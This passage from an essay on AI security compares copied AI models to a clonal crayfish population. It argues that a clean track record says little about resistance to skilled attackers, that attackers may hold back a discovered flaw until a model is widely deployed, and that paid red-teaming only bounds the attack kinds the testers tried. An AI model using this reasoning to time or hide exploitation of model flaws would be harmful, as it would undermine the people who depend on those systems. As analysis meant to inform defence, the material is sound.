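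A population that is varied overall can also be uniform in the jobs that matter most, as in the CrowdStrike failure. Branwen expects each clan to take over the occupations that suit it best. If one clan supplied nearly all the surgeons, a weakness in that clan could close almost every operating theatre. AI models could divide up work in the same way, so counting the models behind each essential service is more useful than counting the models on sale.

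### Quiet records

A copied mind with a clean record may, like the marbled crayfish, have been lucky not to have met a dangerous enemy. A billion ordinary conversations show that a model can handle ordinary users, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a skilled attacker.

The absence of trouble so far is even weaker evidence of safety for copied minds than for crayfish. A parasite infects a host as soon as it can, but a person who discovers a flaw in a model can keep it secret until more copies are running or until those copies control something worth stealing. The flaw becomes more valuable as the model spreads, so attackers may wait longest to exploit the models people depend on most.

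Developers can expose a model to some enemies before its release by paying people to attack it. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. The result covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought to try.
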